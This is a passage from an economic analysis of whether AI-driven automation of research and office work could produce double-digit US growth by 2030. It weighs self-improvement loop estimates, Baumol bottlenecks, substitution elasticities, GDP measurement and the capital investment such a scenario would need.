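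Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, the evaluation group where Tom Cunningham works, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to only 2 to 4 percent per point. Even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one of its inputs. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, which an average over 16 points would not show. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

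The threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort still triples but efficiency rises tenfold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold, the threshold is 18 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These inputs are too uncertain to establish whether the loop is above or below the point at which it sustains itself, but the calculation does make it unlikely that the loop is far above that point.

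Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a more dramatic conclusion from similar data. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, finds that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. If so, the return to research is above 1, and the first systems that could fully automate AI development might create far better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

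Much of the disagreement comes from different measures of research effort. Forethought counts only human researchers. But the laboratories' computing power has been growing about as fast as their staff, and if part of past progress came from running more experiments, crediting all of it to people exaggerates what additional researchers could achieve on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and computing power, which seems better for a question about fixed computing power.

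A later Forethought piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, puts the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent to a loop through better chip designs and 80 percent to one through the production of more chips. The more likely loops are also slower, because producing more chips means building factories. Even if these odds are right, a loop that needs new factories could do little for growth by January 2030.

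### Computing power and other limits

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to conduct experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which a growing workforce of AI systems builds still better AI systems, and lists computing power for experiments, along with training data, among the things that could slow it. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a public product. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, many of their experiments would have to wait.

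How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. Two of Cunningham's coauthors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this in 2025 from how laboratories responded to changing prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. One reason for optimism is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared AI's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so about half the time. If AI continues to improve at choosing what to try, the same chips will produce more progress. But 64 percent is a modest advantage, and far from enough to make experiments unnecessary.

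Some better algorithms may also be useless without more chips. A 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which a model's ability equals the training computing T multiplied by the smaller of T and the algorithm's quality. If T is 10, improving the algorithm from 5 to 10 raises ability from 50 to 100, but improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs. If computing power stopped growing, laboratories would have a reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, and might find them.

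Another limit is how much research people or machines can do at the same time. A team of ten does not finish a project ten times as fast as one person if each step depends on the last. Standard growth models assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for the enormous numbers of AI researchers that automation would allow. The author still expects that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, only later. The same objection applies to the ideas equation in the Anthropic model, where twice as much research always produces ideas twice as fast.

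AI may also be good at only some parts of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones shows that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give a version of this argument for AI software. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each cost $50 million in computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to just over $50 million, and no further improvement to that process could bring it below $50 million. They call the result a growth spurt, meaning rapid progress that stalls at the part AI can't improve.

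They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as in making existing software run faster, and least in inventing new model designs, where researchers need an expensive test to learn whether an idea works. Data could also be a bottleneck. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Filtering may be a one-time gain, but AI could help design the practice environments in which newer models learn by trial and error, which might keep the loop of self-improvement going.

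### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

AI is doing a quickly growing share of AI research, according to the laboratories' own figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The ratio of work that Claude led to work that it didn't, the measure used in the earlier comparison of adoption speeds, doubled about every five weeks, far faster than AI is spreading through the rest of the economy.

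Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the figure would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its part in a project. More importantly, the 26 percent measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the research would have taken 74 percent of the old time, a speed-up of about 35 percent. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller, since people supervised Claude's work and this may have taken up much of the time saved.

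OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These are real tasks from OpenAI's research, which makes them better evidence than a benchmark. But staff chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably chose ones that suited the agents, so the 46 percent success rate does not measure how much of all research agents can do. Success on tasks that take a few hours also does not carry over directly to projects that take several weeks. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and agents succeeded at each 46 percent of the time without human help, the project would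 succeed about 2 percent of the time. Agents can retry and people can correct them, so the real odds are better, and a success rate that doubles in seven months improves them quickly.

Other measures point in the same direction but are similarly ambiguous. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but engineers estimated that their productivity rose only fourfold, so code volume probably exaggerates progress. In the two companies' published tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems.

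The theory depends on how much a better model speeds up the creation of the next one, and none of these numbers measures that. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research, and suggest trials to measure how more capable models affect productivity. Laboratories could do most of this without revealing how their models work.

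### From better AI research to better office work

AI that improves itself quickly might improve mostly at tasks that resemble AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for AI to keep improving itself. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Progress would then be rapid in software, mathematics and games, where a computer can check the answer, and slower in messier work.

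The extreme scenario needs the broad kind of explosion. Its gain of 0.80 applies to 80 percent of knowledge work, most of which has no automatic check. AI can learn within seconds from whether a program passes its tests, while a manager may need a year to find out whether a reorganisation was a good idea. An explosion confined to easily checked tasks would bring major results in mathematics and much cheaper software, but leave much of that 80 percent unaffected.

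However, narrow progress could lead to broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while optimising benchmark scores, discovers how to learn new tasks from very few examples. That system could learn an insurance office's procedures the way a new employee does. The timing of such a discovery is one of the least predictable parts of the scenario.

The schedule is also tight. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but on the extreme path over two-fifths of the increase in AI's reach has to happen by the start of that year. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. If such a system arrived then, only a year would remain for better models to follow and for firms to put them to use.

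Forecasters outside the laboratories were more cautious when METR asked them in August 2025 whether the growth of effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median AI expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave it 8 percent. They made these forecasts before AI's share of research rose sharply in 2026, and they might well answer differently now.

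The scenario doesn't need an explosion, though. Computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so better algorithms account for roughly 40 percent of the growth in effective computing power. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while the supply of chips kept growing as before, capabilities would improve about 40 percent faster. The three and a half years to January 2030 would then bring five years of progress at the old rate, even if the loop never became self-sustaining. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply while Claude led at most about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so Anthropic may be overstating how much self-improvement the scenario requires in work that a client can specify in a brief. There is much less evidence that faster AI research would by 2030 produce the abilities needed for work that depends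 on knowing an organisation and its people.

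## The work AI leaves undone as a limit on growth

Even if AI became good at nearly all office work, people would still have to build houses, cook meals and set broken bones. Many economists doubt that AI will bring double-digit growth because they expect this remaining work to hold back the economy however good AI becomes. The argument is strong, but it is more about how long fast growth could last than about whether growth could reach 15 percent in 2029.

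### Baumol's effect, premise by premise

The economist Benjamin Jones gives the clearest short statement of the argument in a review of Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth. His version has four premises.

Tasks are complements, as in the scenario's model. Ten free contract reviews, for example, are no substitute for a repaired roof. A weak link is a task that improves slowly and limits everything that depends on it.

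Some tasks improve slowly, and Jones lists generating electricity, travelling across town, mining, and fixing a broken window or a broken limb. He adds that automation alone may not help. Self-driving cars would save the driver's time, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town sooner and might worsen traffic.

Spending shifts towards tasks where productivity grows slowly. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Progress like this made food cheap, and agriculture's share of GDP fell from about half to a couple of percent. Computing followed the same pattern. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year.

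Growth therefore falls towards the pace of the slow tasks, because it is an average weighted by spending. Another reviewer of Davidson's report, quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, imagines an economy with two products. If productivity doubles every year in one and never improves in the other, overall growth falls towards zero, and this happens sooner if the first product improves faster.

The model by Korinek and colleagues can show how quickly this happens. Suppose AI did all knowledge work, which accounts for 37 percent of spending before AI, and the cost of that work fell by 26 percent a year (0.30 in logarithms) while nothing else improved. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as in the scenarios.

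| Years | Knowledge work's share of spending | Growth of TFP at that point | TFP compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 percent | 11 percent a year | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 22 percent | 6.6 percent a year | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 12 percent | 3.5 percent a year | 2.0 times |
| 20 | 3 percent | 0.9 percent a year | 2.4 times |

AI improves as fast in year 20 as in year 1, but by then very little spending goes to what it does. We can infer from the premises where growth ends up, but little about the first few years. In this example, growth starts at 11 percent and is still above 6 percent after five years.

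### How high the ceiling is

The same model can be used to calculate the most that AI could achieve. At an elasticity of 0.5, its price index is the square of Σ ω√c, where c is the cost of each task, equal to 1 before AI, and ω is the task's share of spending. When a task becomes free, its term drops out of the sum. If tasks that made up a share s of spending become free, the index falls to (1 − s)² and TFP rises to 1/(1 − s)² times its old level.

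In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of labour tasks. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so these tasks make up 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent, of spending. AI does them for 55 percent less, which raises TFP by 13.4 percent. If AI did them for free, TFP would rise to 1/0.82², or 1.49 times its old level, so cheaper AI could more than triple the gain without automating any more tasks.

All knowledge work comes to 0.624 × 0.60, or 37.4 percent, of spending. Making it free would raise TFP to 1/0.626², or 2.55 times its old level. The growth rate depends on how long that takes:

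- Over five years, TFP would grow by about 21 percent a year.
- Over ten years, it would grow by about 10 percent a year.
- Over twenty years, it would grow by a little under 5 percent a year.

So the same ceiling is compatible with an unprecedented boom or with growth that Moll and Imas would consider a reasonable baseline. But it rules out a tenfold rise in the economy's productivity through office work alone.

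This ceiling applies to productivity, and output could rise by more or less. With today's stock of machines and buildings, output would roughly double, because former office workers could take up building and cooking but could not do the work of machines. If investors supplied capital as readily as Korinek's team assumes, and people could change jobs freely, output would rise nearly sixfold.

### The number that sets the ceiling

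These results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, and economists disagree about its value. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that some estimates exceed 1. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). The default value in Epoch AI's GATE model, which Potlogea and Ho describe in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), corresponds to 0.61. Davidson has used two-thirds. For any elasticity σ below 1, the formula raises 1/(1 − s) to the power 1/(1 − σ).

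| Elasticity | Who uses it | TFP if 30 percent of labour tasks become free | TFP if all knowledge work becomes free | Yearly TFP growth if all knowledge work becomes free over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.33 times | 1.95 times | 7 percent |
| 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues | 1.49 times | 2.55 times | 10 percent |
| 0.61 | GATE | 1.65 times | 3.3 times | 13 percent |
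| 0.67 | Davidson | 1.81 times | 4.1 times | 15 percent |
| 0.9 | for comparison | 7.3 times | 109 times | 60 percent |

At 1 or above there is no ceiling, because enough of one task can always make up for a lack of another.

Jones and Tonetti make a good case that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Economists have more evidence on the elasticity between capital and labour in the economy as a whole, and most estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because the economy-wide figure also reflects firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. They also point to computers, whose share of business income peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously over the same period. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share should have risen.

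All of this evidence comes from past decades, and AI may be able to replace things that earlier software could not. The value of 0.5 is also too cautious in one respect. Korinek and colleagues apply it even to two performances of the same task, so in their model a contract review by AI is a poor substitute for one by a lawyer, although a company that trusted both would hardly care who did the work. A value somewhat below 1 still seems to fit the evidence best, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.67 is enough to double the ceiling.

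In the extreme scenario, the choice of elasticity makes little difference to output. When workers can move freely, the model gives a gain in log output of about 0.35 at an elasticity of 0.3, 0.36 at 0.5 and 0.39 at 0.9. The results are close because AI does 30 percent of labour tasks and makes them 55 percent cheaper, which is not enough to shift spending very far by 2030. Someone who rejects the 15 percent figure because of weak links would therefore need a reason other than a low elasticity.

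Part of the disagreement over ceilings comes from whether workers freed by automation are assumed to move to the remaining tasks, rather than from the elasticity. In their exchange about Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income per person by only 50 percent, and Davidson replied that output would quadruple. Davidson's result follows from an elasticity of two-thirds. Jones mentioned only "the usual bottleneck parameter", and his result implies about 0.37. Both calculations keep the output of the other tasks unchanged. If the workers from the automated half moved to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks would have twice as many workers, and both results would double, to three and eight times the old output.

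Jones and Tonetti make the same simplification when they estimate that infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only 18 percent. Such figures suit the first few years, before many people have retrained, and the higher figures apply once they have. In the extreme scenario, most displaced workers have not yet moved into other occupations by 2030, and wages in those occupations are 34 percent above the no-AI path, a sign that their work is the weak link.

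### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of past growth came from automation and then projected the same process forward. Their model divides tasks between people and machines in the same way as the scenario's model. To estimate the share of tasks that machines do, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They then combined these shares with official statistics on output, labour and capital.

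One study found that switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while people hardly do. Productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster on tasks machines did than on tasks people did. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving, total factor productivity growth through 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

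These findings support the bottleneck argument, since improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping much. They also show that the economy has avoided stagnation by giving machines more of the slow tasks. But they depend on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic" measurement. If the true rate of automation was half as high as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the historical case for the bottleneck argument largely disappears.

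In their projections, Jones and Tonetti add that new ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation and then more ideas. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. If people keep even 3 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.

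Neither path comes close to 15 percent growth by 2030. A major reason is that the human share of tasks shrinks slowly in the model. In private business, machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and at that pace they would need about 21 years to take over 30 percent of them. In the extreme scenario, AI does this in less than six years. By the time firms in that scenario switch to AI, it is already 55 percent cheaper than a person, so the switch brings a large gain. AI can be that much cheaper because adoption is slow, which gives it years to improve before a firm starts using it.

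The paper's critics mostly question whether the past is a good guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. Nor does it include digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment.

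The point about research matters most in the long run. When builders become expensive, a machine that lays bricks becomes more valuable, and someone will try to invent it. But inventing, testing and selling it could take much of a decade, too long to affect growth in 2029. Digital workers would arrive faster, but as long as they can do only knowledge work, they would add to a kind of labor that is already plentiful.

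### Why GATE predicts much faster growth

In simulations with the GATE model, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to matter more, but they report that even much stricter bottlenecks usually do not prevent a large acceleration in growth.

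They considered the default run's prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely when they published it in 2025, so they added three obstacles. Developers receive only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and people whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

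The different elasticities, 0.3 for Jones and Tonetti and 0.61 for GATE, explain only a small part of the gap. Three other assumptions matter more:

- **Speed.** In GATE the world invests whatever amount would be best for consumption in the long run, which comes to $25 trillion in 2025 alone. Such spending automates tasks within a few years, while Jones and Tonetti extrapolate rates from decades in which machines spread slowly.
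- **Use.** GATE has no delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it. The extreme scenario also has AI doing 30 percent of labour tasks, but to get there AI must be able to do 50 percent.
- **Physical work.** GATE does not model robots separately. Its AI can take on any task once it has enough computing power, including plumbing and nursing, so the hardest tasks to automate are no different in kind from the rest.

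GATE also leaves out some things that would raise growth, such as TFP growth from other sources.

A model in which AI can take over 30 percent of tasks within a few years will produce very fast growth for a while, whatever happens afterwards. The extreme scenario is an example, with growth of 15.4 percent when AI does 30 percent of labour tasks. Charles Jones is a coauthor of both that scenario and the paper in which growth rises by half a percentage point in fifty years. Their results are compatible because they rest on very different assumptions about how quickly firms automate. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people who are certain of explosive growth and people who are certain it cannot happen are both overconfident. That seems fair, though GATE's investment figure is so far from what companies spend that its projected dates deserve little weight.

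### Where the money would go

Moll and Imas express the bottleneck argument as a condition on spending. Their second assumption for double-digit growth is that people and firms keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. They say this assumption would fail because of messy jobs, relational goods, scarce physical inputs, or anything else consumers want that still takes some work AI cannot do.

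Messy jobs are hard to automate because their parts are hard to separate and describe. In *Take the messy job*, Owens (2026) reports on a new book by three economists who argue that the jobs most likely to survive AI are the messiest, not the hardest. A clinic's office manager might handle a late delivery, a frightened patient and a broken printer within ten minutes, using knowledge that nobody wrote down. AI can solve harder problems, but first someone has to tell it what the problem is. If such jobs are common, they are weak links within knowledge work, and the extreme scenario's assumption that AI reaches 80 percent of knowledge work is too high.

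Relational goods are things people value partly because a person was involved. Therapy and live music might be examples. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas described the relational sector as a likely source of scarcity in an automated economy, since the number of people is limited. If AI made everything else cheap, people could spend most of their income on relational goods, and measured growth would depend on therapists and bands, who improve slowly.

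It is less clear whether this would limit growth the way a shortage of electricity does. The economist Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which output needs to keep expanding, from supplementary work, which it does not. He argues that if AI can do everything, it eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, and people keep some of the supplementary work. The economy then grows in line with computing power. Live music is probably supplementary, and much of the relational sector may be too. But his result assumes AI that needs no human help with any task, including physical ones, which goes far beyond the extreme scenario.

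The simplest limit is physical inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI creates no land or natural resources, and that software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so making it free would raise output by a limited amount. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, argues that even 3.5 percent annual growth would make the world economy about 30 times larger after a century, and that the world does not have enough of the resources it now uses to produce that much. Physical limits on this scale hardly matter for a US economy that is a third larger by 2030, but the supply of electricity and building sites could matter much sooner.

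Davidson makes the best case for continued spending on knowledge work in his reply to Benjamin Jones. He argues that expert advice is in short supply today and that people would want far more medical advice, teaching and therapy if they were nearly free, so output could rise a great deal before spending shifted elsewhere. Jones answered that he saw no reason for a delay, because prices fall as soon as quantities rise. Jones is right about the timing, but in the worked example above, TFP doubles in ten years even though the share of spending that goes to knowledge work begins to fall at once.

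### One hundred million experts

In a July 2026 thought experiment, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked how much the US economy would grow if, instead of AI, it gained 100 million expert immigrants who could do only cognitive work.

The country has roughly 100 million knowledge workers, so the newcomers would double that number. In the scenario's production model, output would rise by 23 percent if the stock of capital stayed the same and everyone kept doing their current kind of work. It would rise by 30 percent if nearly two-fifths of the existing knowledge workers moved into building, care and other work that the newcomers could not do. Once the stock of capital had grown in proportion to the workforce, output would be about 62 percent higher.

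This makes the extreme scenario's 32 percent easier to imagine, since 100 million additional experts would produce about that much before the capital stock caught up. If they arrived over three and a half years, they would add 6 to 8 percentage points a year to growth. If nobody changed jobs and the capital stock stayed the same, an unlimited number of experts would raise output by only 60 percent, so the first 100 million would bring more than a third of the possible gain.

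The comparison is misleading in several ways, and Moll and Imas warn that AI differs from a sudden influx of workers. Immigrants need homes, food and doctors, which would worsen the shortage of physical labor, while AI needs chips and electricity. Immigrants also understand what a colleague means and can take responsibility for a decision, so they are easier to employ than today's AI. The number of immigrants in the experiment is fixed, while profits from AI can pay for more AI. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to how much an economy gains from a burst of additional thinking, but a poor one to how long growth would continue.

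### Robots

These calculations all assume that people still do the physical work, since Korinek and colleagues leave robots out of their model. If robots could do that work too, making every labour task free would raise TFP to 1/0.4², or 6.25 times its old level, compared with 2.55 times for knowledge work alone.

Physical work is harder for machines than its low pay suggests. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. Evolution refined walking, vision and the use of hands over millions of years but never prepared people for chess. Someone also has to build, deliver and repair each robot, whereas a company can run a new AI model on existing computers as soon as it is available.

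Robots could still add to growth by 2030 without being common. Suppose they did a tenth of all non-knowledge work, or 3.8 percent of labour tasks, at the same 55 percent saving as AI in offices. They would be doing the work of about six million people. By the same shortcut that gives the scenario a gain of 0.346 in output per worker, robots would add about 0.045. That would help, but it would not decide whether growth reached 15 percent, and building enough robots to do this work in three years would be a remarkable feat of manufacturing. Robots would also take some of the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

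AI can ease the physical bottleneck without robots. Davidson suggested that AI could guide people through practical work in real time, so that a novice with an earpiece might repair a boiler almost as well as an experienced plumber. If such guidance made all non-knowledge workers 10 percent more productive, TFP would rise by a little over 2 percent at today's spending shares. If knowledge work were already free, the same improvement would raise TFP by about 3.4 percent, because physical work would then make up a larger share of spending. Companies are likely to look for such improvements because they become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper.

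### What GDP would record

Falling prices also affect measured growth. Real GDP adds up different things, from haircuts to software, by weighting each by its price. US statisticians update the weights every year, so a product counts for less as it gets cheaper.

Suppose a kind of work that AI can do takes up 10 percent of spending, and its price falls by 90 percent over several years. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, people would buy about 3.4 times as much of it. Its share of spending would fall to 3.4 percent, and output of everything else would rise by 7 percent as resources moved there. Total output would rise by about 30 percent at the old prices, but real GDP would rise by only 15 percent because its weights change as prices do. If the price then fell by another 90 percent, AI's output would more than triple again, but GDP would gain only about 5 percent more.

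The lower figure values each additional contract review at what customers pay for it, and when reviews cost almost nothing, one more is worth almost nothing to them. The number of questions AI answers or the amount of code it writes will grow much faster than output in the national accounts, and both measures can be right.

However, GDP misses some gains. If AI finds a new treatment, there is no earlier price to compare it with, so GDP will include little of its value to patients. Free services also barely count toward GDP. Moll and Imas therefore caution that GDP may not fully capture AI's benefits to people, even though they expect growth to stay in single digits.

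The 15.4 percent figure in the extreme scenario already allows for changes in the weights of tasks, because Korinek and colleagues' price index gives a task less weight as its cost falls. Forecasts that start from counts of AI's output need the same adjustment before they can be compared with that figure.

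## The capital the scenario would need

More than half of the extreme scenario's gain in output comes from extra capital. The supply of that capital is one of the least tested parts of the model. It depends on a single number, which Korinek and colleagues did not measure and kept the same in all three scenarios.

### How the model supplies capital

On the no-AI path, a firm pays $11.50 a year in rent to use $100 of capital. About $5 of that covers wear and obsolescence, which leaves the owner a net return of 6.5 percent. Owners supply about 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in the rent, so the elasticity of capital supply is about 3.

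In the extreme scenario the rent rises by 16 percent, to about $13.35, and the net return reaches 8.3 percent. Since 1.16 cubed is 1.56, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger.

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3. They started from a 2022 study by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in which households hold more wealth when wealth earns more. That study's estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 6. Korinek and colleagues halved it because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply and because the economy in the study takes decades to reach its new level of wealth. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but they chose it because the capital that automates office work is mostly computing equipment, which companies can finance in a world market and build within a year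 or two.

They also reran the extreme scenario with other elasticities. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes the same share of the gain arrives in the final year in each run.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Net return to capital | Capital, compared with the no-AI path | GDP, compared with the no-AI path | Growth in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 percent | 33.5 percent higher | 21.3 percent higher | about 11 percent |
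| 3 (the scenario) | 8.3 percent | 56.3 percent higher | 32.4 percent higher | 15.4 percent |
| 6 | 7.5 percent | 67.1 percent higher | 37.2 percent higher | about 17 percent |
| Infinite | 6.5 percent | 82.2 percent higher | 43.3 percent higher | about 19 percent |

An infinite elasticity describes a small country that can borrow any amount from abroad at an unchanged return. At the low end, an elasticity of 1 lowers growth by about 4 percentage points under the same assumptions about AI.

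Even the lowest row may be too generous, because the supply curve makes the capital stock in any month depend only on that month's rent. The model also doesn't divide output between consumption and investment, so capital can grow faster than the country could build it.

### Sixty-six trillion dollars

GDP on the no-AI path is about $33.5 trillion in January 2030, at 2025 prices, and capital is 3.5 times that, or $117 trillion. The extreme scenario needs 56.3 percent more capital than this. The extra $66 trillion is almost two years of the country's no-AI output.

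Building this capital between mid-2026 and January 2030 would take about $19 trillion a year on top of normal investment. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* cites figures that imply total US private fixed investment, including housing, of about $5.7 trillion in 2027, so investment would have to more than quadruple.

The scenario would need the most investment in its last year, 2029. The shortcut used to estimate its gain in output also implies that capital would be about 29 percent above the no-AI path in January 2029, so the stock would have to grow from roughly $148 trillion to $182 trillion during the year. Replacing worn-out capital would cost another $8 trillion, bringing total investment to about $43 trillion. GDP would average about $41 trillion that year, so the United States would have to invest more than it produced and import everything it consumed.

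During its investment boom in the early 2010s, China showed that a large economy can invest about 45 percent of its GDP, compared with the 24 percent that the Anthropic model implies for the United States in normal times. If the United States had switched to 45 percent in mid-2026, its capital stock would be about 20 percent above the no-AI path by 2030. If the pattern in the table continues, GDP would then be roughly 13 percent higher, and growth in the final year would be around 8 percent, about half the scenario's 15 percent, even if AI met every other assumption.

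### What AI companies spend

The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital in 2025. In a paper summarised by Windfall Trust, Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter estimate that this will rise to $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. Spending over those two years would total less than 3 percent of the $66 trillion.

These sums are already straining the companies' finances. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares.

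The spending is nevertheless large enough to affect the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that AI data centres, hardware and networking took 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double their earlier share. It also reports that official statistics miss most of the income that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, generates in the United States. They have therefore understated GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. An error of that size would make it harder to tell the modest scenario from the substantial one, but growth of 15 percent would still show in the statistics.

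In the GATE model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is 24 percent of world output, far more than companies invest. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that, so even enormous spending would pay off if it brought full automation forward. To explain why companies invest so much less, Potlogea and Ho added weaker rewards for developers and uncertainty among investors, as in their slower growth runs, but the figure fell only to about 15 percent. They suggest that investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may be following one another, and they concede that investors may see flaws in the model. That last explanation deserves more weight than they give it, since investors willing to put up a trillion dollars a year do not lack ambition.

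### Borrowing from abroad

Foreign lenders could provide part of this capital. AI investment already favours the United States, where 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

However, the sums are too large for this to solve the problem. The world saves roughly $30 trillion a year, and most of it goes to replacing and expanding capital elsewhere. An extra $19 trillion a year for one country would take well over half of world saving. In 2029 alone, the extra capital would come to about $32 trillion, which is more than the total.

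The US would also have to import the goods that foreign lending paid for, so its trade deficit would have to average about half of GDP, compared with about 3 percent in recent years. Ports, shipyards and foreign factories could not expand that fast.

If foreigners supplied all the extra capital and earned 8.3 percent on it, they would receive about 12 percent of US GDP every year. GDP would grow as in the scenario, but Americans' income would grow much less.

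### How much of the capital is for AI

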